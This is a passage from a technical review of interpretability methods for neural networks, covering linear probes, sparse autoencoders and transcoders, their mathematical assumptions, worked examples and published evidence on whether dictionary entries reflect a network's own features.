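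The way researchers fit a probe can cause part of the trouble. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. If the coordinates are uncorrelated directions, ordinary regression gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Suppose a useful direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, while a useless one has an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the useless direction dominates the weights. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01.

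In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues took one person's activation along the probe's direction and put it into the model's processing of another person's name. With the unpenalised probe, this moved the predicted decade of birth no closer to the first person's. With the best ridge probe, it roughly halved the squared error. The unpenalised probe's error also rose sharply on new people, so a held-out test gave some warning of the failure. A held-out test gave no warning in a toy transformer that had to track the probabilities of three hidden states. The unpenalised probe read these probabilities from held-out sequences with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Steering with the ridge probe did work, so the network was using the information, but along a different direction.

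A probe can ignore directions that have little effect on later layers and lose little accuracy. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect, median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering improved substantially, often working about as well as steering with the mean difference.

All of this assumes that the feature has a direction. Suppose a layer represents a temperature t by the point (t, t²). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads t without error, but the points lie on a curve, and moving a point along (1, 0) takes it off that curve. Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, warns against inferring a linear representation from a successful linear probe. In tests on pretrained vision models, he found more structure than a random network would provide, but much less than a fully linear representation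 would.

### Do learned dictionaries make better probes?

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the directions a network uses, a probe built from a few of its dictionary entries should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

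The researchers selected the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data, so that the test results could not influence the choice. When SAE probes were among the options, they were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve results when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes. One dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

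SAE probes had looked better in some earlier work, and Kantamneni and colleagues trace part of the difference to weak baselines. On 60 of the datasets, they let SAE probes use every token of a text while ordinary probes saw only the last one, and the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. Once ordinary probes could also combine tokens, this fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, agrees that the baseline matters but adds that the studies also differ in other ways, so their results need not contradict each other. In one success for the SAE, a single dictionary entry that responded to ungrammatical text was better than logistic regression at judging sentences mislabelled in the dataset.

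*Shaped SAEs* (2026) improved only marginally on earlier dictionaries on the same 113 datasets. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, ordinary probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. Since the features were known to exist, the dictionaries were recovering them imperfectly, but the probes had labels for every feature and the dictionaries had none. These comparisons are a good reason to use an ordinary probe for a feature one can already name and label, but much weaker evidence against using a dictionary to look for features one cannot yet name or label.

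## How does dictionary learning look for features that no single neuron carries?

A researcher can look for features that nobody has named by collecting many activation vectors and running an algorithm that searches for a list of directions, called the dictionary, so that each vector can be built by adding together a few entries. The researcher then works out what each entry stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

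Researchers applied similar methods to word vectors long before applying them to transformers. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a list otherwise drawn from one coordinate. The participants succeeded 46% of the time with ordinary coordinates and 92% with sparse ones. Word vectors have no neurons, so the study didn't test whether people would have done as well with neurons.

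### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two layers. For an activation vector x, the first layer, the encoder, calculates a strength for every dictionary entry i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ).

The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

The weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are all learned. F is the number of entries, usually many times the number of neurons. Training minimises the average of

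‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total strength and so pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Neither term depends on what an entry means to a person or on how the model uses it later.

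The penalty also lowers the strengths of the entries that remain. Suppose a single feature is active with strength s, the dictionary contains exactly its direction, and the autoencoder assigns it strength f. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, so the assigned strength is too low by λ/2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets all others to zero. This removes the shrinkage but uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs. A third option, JumpReLU, leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

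### Two features from three neurons

Suppose three neurons represent four features, each spread over all three neurons, and the autoencoder has already learned their directions. For round numbers, the directions here have length √3 instead of 1. Let b = (5, 5, 5), let all cᵢ be zero, and let each entry's encoder weights be half its direction. The model reads a French recipe, and the activation vector is (9, 5, 5). Subtracting b leaves (4, 0, 0), from which the encoder calculates:

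| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| recipe | (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| poem | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| question | (−1, −1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

The decoder returns (5, 5, 5) + 2·(1, 1, 1) + 2·(1, −1, −1) = (9, 5, 5), which matches the original activations exactly. Someone looking at the neurons would see only that neuron 1 was unusually active.

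Three numbers can't normally determine four unknown strengths. Here the four directions add up to zero, so raising all four strengths by the same amount t changes nothing, and (2 + t, 2 + t, t, t) reconstructs the vector perfectly for any t. But the total strength is 4 + 4t, so the L1 penalty selects t = 0, where only two features are active. ReLU is also needed because, if negative strengths were allowed, −2 for "poem" and −2 for "question" would also give (4, 0, 0).

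The same encoder gives the wrong strength for French text that isn't a recipe. When French has strength 2, the vector minus b is (2, 2, 2), and the encoder outputs 3. No other weights would be right in every case. To give the correct strength for French when any one of the other features is also present, the French weights must give 1 for the French direction and 0 for the other three. But the French direction is minus the sum of the other three, so weights that give 0 for those also give 0 for French.

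O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that if two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, a one-step encoder can't recover the strengths of all the features, even where sparse coding could. Sparse coding is slower because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector. In their experiments, encoders with additional layers recovered artificial features better and produced more interpretable dictionary entries for GPT-2.

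A better encoder may not help us understand the model. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and chose the autoencoder partly because it is weak. Like an MLP block, its encoder computes one weighted sum and one nonlinearity per neuron, whereas a much stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder breaks up the activations at one point in the network but doesn't show how the network computed them. To connect an entry before an MLP block to an entry after it, a researcher has to follow its effect through the block's neurons, and whether each neuron passes on a change depends on the rest of the input.

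Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the block instead. A transcoder has the same two layers as a sparse autoencoder and the same penalty, but it receives the input of the MLP block and must predict the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F).

Each entry then reads from the residual stream with one vector and writes back to it with another. An earlier entry's direct effect on one in a later layer is the earlier entry's strength times the dot product of its writing vector and the later entry's reading vector. If the dot product is 1.5 and the strength is 2, the earlier entry adds 3 to the later one's weighted sum. The dot product is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to find which tokens most directly activate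 one entry. These included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and they concluded that the entry responds to Polish surnames.

They also compared 50 transcoder entries with 50 autoencoder entries from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder entries and 38 of the autoencoder entries, so transcoders seemed at least as easy to interpret. But they looked only at the examples that activated each entry most strongly, which can make an entry seem more specific than it is.

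Autoencoders and transcoders give different kinds of answer about local codes. An autoencoder trained on neuron activations expresses each entry as a weighting of those neurons. A transcoder never receives the neurons' activations. Its entries are substitutes for neurons, since each entry has weights for reading and weights for writing, as a neuron does. Comparing an entry's weights with a neuron's shows whether the entry is a copy of that neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many entries are copies.

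Both methods remain in use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Each has about 16,000 to a million entries, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active at a time. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends autoencoders on the residual stream for finding features and transcoders for tracing circuits, although the team has made basic research on such tools a lower priority.

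### What the method assumes

Most of the assumptions are in the decoder's formula, which treats each feature as a direction and adds features together without letting them change one another. The sparsity penalty adds the assumption that few features are active at once, and fixing the number of dictionary entries adds the assumption that a finite list is enough. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the autoencoder as a fast approximation to sparse coding, which is the natural method only if one already believes that features are directions.

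Some direct evidence supports addition. Klindt and colleagues gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The first two activation vectors added up to something close to the third, and further examples, ten in all, showed the same tendency. But addition can't fully explain how features combine because, like Thorpe's semi-local code, it doesn't preserve which colour belongs to which shape.

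Dictionary learning also makes the strong assumption that the list of features is finite. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, estimates that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only in a dictionary with about a billion working entries. A quantity that varies along a curve, such as the temperature represented by (t, t²), has no single direction, so a dictionary can only approximate it, and a closer approximation takes more entries.

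Good reconstruction from few entries doesn't confirm that a dictionary has found the network's features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector with one active entry by having an entry for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network, despite being perfectly sparse and accurate.

### When sparse coding provably recovers the features

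If the assumptions hold, researchers can derive mathematically when the true features are recoverable. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into three steps. First, theorems about training establish that the network represents the underlying features linearly. Second, results from compressed sensing establish that a sparse method can separate them. Third, tests with people check whether the results are interpretable.

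In their preprint, Klindt and colleagues base the first step on a theorem about classifiers. Under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, a classifier trained to the lowest possible loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. This can be written as y = Φz, where y is the layer's activations, z lists the strengths of the N features, and Φ is a matrix with M rows, one per dimension of the layer. The theorem assumes that M equals N, but superposition requires N to be larger, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that some variables, such as an object's orientation, may not fit a linear representation.

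The second step requires that at most K of the N features are active at once and that M is larger than a constant times K·log(N/K). With the constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, the minimum number of dimensions is:

| Features (N) | Active at once (K) | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 2,400 |
| 100 million | 300 | 3,800 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6,900 |

Multiplying the number of features by a hundred requires only about 60% more dimensions, while roughly tripling the number of active features requires nearly three times as many dimensions. The real constant may be larger than 1, so the table shows the trend but doesn't give a safe limit for any model.

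The directions must also be different enough. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with a small δ. In words, any small group of feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. To tell any two codes with K active features apart, this must hold for groups of 2K, since the difference between two such codes can involve that many features. The three-neuron example fails this test because its four directions are dependent, and it worked only because strengths couldn't be negative.

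Compressed sensing assumes that Φ is known, but dictionary learning has to find it from the data, which works only if features occur in varied combinations. If French and recipes in the example always occurred together with equal strength, the activations would show only their sum, (2, 0, 0). No algorithm could separate them, and the pair would look like one feature stored in neuron 1. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) make varied combinations a formal condition, along with low reconstruction error and a version of restricted isometry that has to hold only for combinations that occur. They also prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet assign different strengths to the same input. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends such guarantees to the realistic case where the number of features is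 unknown, but still requires sparse examples and nearly perpendicular directions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that simple autoencoders fully recover the true features only when these are extremely sparse, with rarely more than one active at a time. In one of their examples, three features lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this failure is unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation vector, and no method could tell which set was the real one.

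These theorems make dictionary learning reasonable to try. We can't use them to show that a language model's dictionary is correct, because checking their conditions on the true features would require already knowing those features.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues therefore had to judge their dictionary by its results. They recorded the activations of the 512 neurons in their one-layer transformer after the ReLU, where each dimension is a single neuron, and concentrated on a dictionary with 4,096 entries. They set aside 460 entries that were never or almost never active. A judge who didn't know which was which found the dictionary entries far easier to interpret than the neurons.

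"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few entries in much more detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this entry, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because the autoencoder was trained without any information about the model's output.

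The researchers then looked for a single neuron that did the same job. Only one of the 512 had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and it had just one such example. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the entry responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The entry's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, so the entry is not a single neuron. Because the direction has length 1, those 27 neurons account for at least 27% of the sum of its squared weights, though the entry may still depend much more on some neurons than on others. The entry also misses some Arabic, since it doesn't activate on the prefix "al-", which has a separate entry in the dictionary.

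An autoencoder might find such patterns in the text itself, even if the model had learned nothing. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of its entries responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained an Arabic entry whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic entry. Both results suggest that the Arabic entry reflects something the model learned, but the researchers had chosen that entry because Arabic script is easy to check.

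To see how much the dictionary leaves out, they replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP block provides, or 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 entries. Such percentages can overstate the reconstruction's quality, because they are measured against a model with the whole component set to zero. OpenAI's largest autoencoder, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 with 16 million entries, scored 98.2% on a similar measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

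### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

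One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the entry's strength at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The dictionary was still far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

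The residual stream has no neurons, so the researchers compared dictionary entries with the MLP neurons of all earlier layers. In a random sample of entries from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no neuron that correlated with them above 0.3. When the researchers inspected the best-matching neurons by hand, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning to the entries.

The low correlations show that most entries aren't copies of single neurons, but an entry can also correlate weakly with a neuron that has a clear, broader meaning. The 1-million-entry dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, and the largest dictionary had eleven more specific ones. If a neuron responded to all mentions of San Francisco and eleven equally common entries each responded to a separate share of them, each entry's correlation with the neuron would be only about √(1/11), or 0.3. The test also compared each entry with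 one neuron at a time, so it couldn't detect a feature that two or three neurons carried together.

### Human tests on image models

Bricken and colleagues relied on a single human judge. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people online for three experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

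The researchers tested 80 neurons per network, recorded after the ReLU. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. This dictionary method, which they used instead of a sparse autoencoder, allows no negative weights or strengths. They then compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest.

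In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed without recognising any pattern, for example by noticing that one image showed a monkey and the reference images didn't. For the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrasting images from similar categories, but they think this only partly solved the problem.

| Network and contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
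|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the dictionary directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the classifiers' decisions were at least as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons. But people were still right about neurons more than three quarters of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are generally unreadable. The method also gave the dictionary an advantage, because it looked for a coherent pattern within images already selected using the neuron. Colin and colleagues leave tests of dictionaries trained on a layer's activations to all kinds of images for future work.

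They also measured how widely each dictionary direction was spread over neurons, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (a single neuron). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over about 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. Most of these directions were therefore far from local codes, although the factorisation itself may have contributed to the spread.

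Colin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's advantage grows with depth. Accuracy for dictionary directions increased with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, with 80 units per network, the two VGG16 correlations, 0.38 and 0.24, are too close to establish a real difference. If deeper layers mixed more features into each neuron, we might also expect neurons to become harder to recognise with depth, but in these experiments they did not.

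## Are the features a dictionary finds the network's own?

A dictionary entry can be easy to interpret even if the network doesn't use it. It may describe a pattern in the text, or combine real features in a way that suits the dictionary's training. Researchers have no list of the true features to check against, so they look for signs that the entries depend on how the dictionary was trained.

### Entries that split

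One such sign is that the entries change with the size of the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet's single San Francisco entry, for example, split into eleven in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which had separate entries for words beginning with a capital L and a small l. They don't consider this splitting a problem in itself, because both entries are easy to recognise. But if the number of L entries depends on the dictionary's size, we can't use the dictionary to find out whether the network has one L feature or two.

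Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving its entries into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others could replace existing entries that behaved similarly. Leask also trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first and found that many entries were combinations of simpler ones, so the entries of large dictionaries are not basic units. An entry for "Einstein", for example, can break down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

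### Entries with gaps

Absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general feature, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Another entry did, and its direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction.

To see why training favours this, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" produces p + c. A dictionary with one entry for each feature needs both entries at strength 1, a total of 2. A dictionary with a combined entry, (p + c)/√2, needs only that entry, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the combined entry has the lower L1 penalty, and under a top-k rule it leaves room for another entry. Encoder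 weights of p − c are enough to keep the general entry inactive on "short", since they give 0 for that word and 1 for other S words.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the "short" entry's contribution strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. Removing everything in that contribution except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The network therefore uses the general "starts with S" direction for "short", although the dictionary's S entry is inactive on that word.

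Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Someone who relies on a single entry to monitor a behaviour could miss the cases that a more specific entry has absorbed.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary's reconstruction also has an error, and the dictionary has no entry for anything the network represents in that error. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B leave 10.6% or 15.6% of the variance unexplained, depending on how many entries are active. Variance is based on squared lengths, so if 15.6% is missing, the typical error is about 39% (√0.156) of the length of the output's typical deviation from its average. Researchers often add the error back when they experiment on a model, as Chanin and colleagues did, which keeps the model's output intact but leaves part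 of the computation unexplained.

A small reconstruction error wouldn't show that a dictionary had found the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%.

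This was a hard test because, by the compressed-sensing formula given earlier, 3,200 features with 20 active need about 100 dimensions even under the most generous constant. But the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent, so the test was not impossible. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in that setting but found almost none of the features.

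### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If interpretable entries reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. As a control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of word embeddings, with new noise each time a word occurred.

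A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 entries sampled per dictionary. Given texts with some tokens marked, it then used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in smaller models, in line with the test by Bricken and colleagues on a shuffled one-layer transformer.

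The entries themselves did differ between trained and untrained networks. One entry from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes, people or training equipment, while one from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. The researchers measured how widely each entry's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not in the untrained ones, whose entries mostly still responded to one or a few tokens.

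Random weights can preserve patterns that are already in the text. If word embeddings are sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse combination of the same features along new directions. A dictionary could therefore find real features of language in a network that has learned nothing about language. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high interpretability score is not enough to credit a feature to the network's training, though they don't conclude that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless.

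Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only slightly from their random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
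| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A partly frozen dictionary can still learn. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The close scores are therefore better evidence against the usual tests than against the trained dictionaries. We need tests that a dictionary can pass only if its entries depend on the network.

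### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary recovers a network's own features, training it again should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

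Dictionaries with 32,768 entries, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries with 131,072 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these entries were hard to explain, but some were not. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1.

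Overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries and after longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than top-k dictionaries. A low overlap may therefore result as much from how the dictionaries were trained as from the network itself.

Two runs can also find the same structure but represent it with different entries. Suppose one dictionary has the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No entry in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any entry in the other, so none would count as shared. Yet the entries within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

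Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. The average entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries recurred either nearly always or almost never. The unstable entries, those that almost never recurred, were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

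As a group, however, the unstable entries covered similar regions of activation space in different runs. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because the unstable entries effectively filled about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and a random direction has about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. The recurring regions suggest that unstable entries are more than noise, but we can't tell from them which directions within those regions the network uses.

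### Entries that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's entries with the neurons it is meant to replace. Shabalin had co-authored *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025).

Their comparison needs a reading and a writing direction for each neuron. The models they studied have gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities:

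a = σ(g)·u, with g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x.

Here x is the block's input, and σ(g) is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for very negative g. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive g, while its sign depends on u. For large g, the derivative of a with respect to x is approximately u·w_gate + g·w_up. The derivative points along w_up + w_gate when u is about equal to g, and along w_up − w_gate when u is about −g. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat every neuron as two units, one for each sign, with separate reading directions and opposite writing directions, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 sign-split neurons.

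A transcoder entry counts as a neuron feature if its encoder matches a neuron's reading direction and its decoder matches the same neuron's writing direction, usually with cosines above 0.7. Matches this close don't happen by accident, since in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, the closest of 20,480 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given entry.

They tested 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features were a small part of most dictionaries but accounted for a large share of the activations, as these examples show:

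| Model | Share of entries, later half of layers | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |

In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up more than half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders, and the share ranged from 14 to 59% across all 13. With a looser threshold of 0.6, measured two thirds of the way through each model, the range was 38 to 83%. "About half" is a fair summary for many of these transcoders, but not all.

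A neuron feature can be an imperfect copy of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder may keep a neuron's clearer activations and drop others. Still, the match suggests that training the transcoder often recovers units the network already had.

### Do the other entries match the computation?

Similar weights show where an entry might have come from. To test whether the entries reproduce what the MLP block computes, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the local derivatives of the block and the transcoder. For a given token, they calculated how much a slight change in each coordinate of the block's input would change each coordinate of its output, which gives a table of numbers called the Jacobian. They calculated the same table for the transcoder, then treated each table as one long vector and took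 the cosine between the two.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other entries together. The Gemma 3 transcoders for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. A cosine of 0.3 is still far from a full match, and keeping only the most active neurons did better in late layers.

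An entry that mixes neurons can score as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the block's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from single neurons. Suppose two neurons have perpendicular reading directions e₁ and e₂ and perpendicular writing directions v₁ and v₂, and contribute equally, so that the Jacobian is v₁e₁ᵀ + v₂e₂ᵀ. An entry that copies neuron 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with the Jacobian, and so does an entry that reads e₁ + e₂ and writes v₁ + v₂. Mixing neurons therefore doesn't by itself explain the low score of the other entries. Those entries could still capture larger changes, such as the difference between two unrelated sentences, which local derivatives don't measure.

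An arithmetic test gave a less clear result than the derivatives. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified 87 entries connected with addition. Removing the 63 that were well aligned with neurons reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24, which the researchers took for artefacts, apparently matter once the others are gone.

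### Which entries recur

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the random-seed test with transcoders. They trained pairs of top-k transcoders of different sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted an entry as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run:

| Entries in the dictionary | Recurring entries | Neuron features | Entries that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
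| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Almost all neuron features recurred. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring entries. The largest dictionary had about 22,000 recurring entries, close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. Only 10,500 of those entries were neuron features, so the recurring entries are not simply the neurons, and the closeness of the two totals may be a coincidence.

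The result also depends on the type of transcoder. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 entries, about 67,000 entries recurred in a second run but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this group but do not explain it. It is the clearest evidence in their paper against treating all entries except neuron features as accidental.

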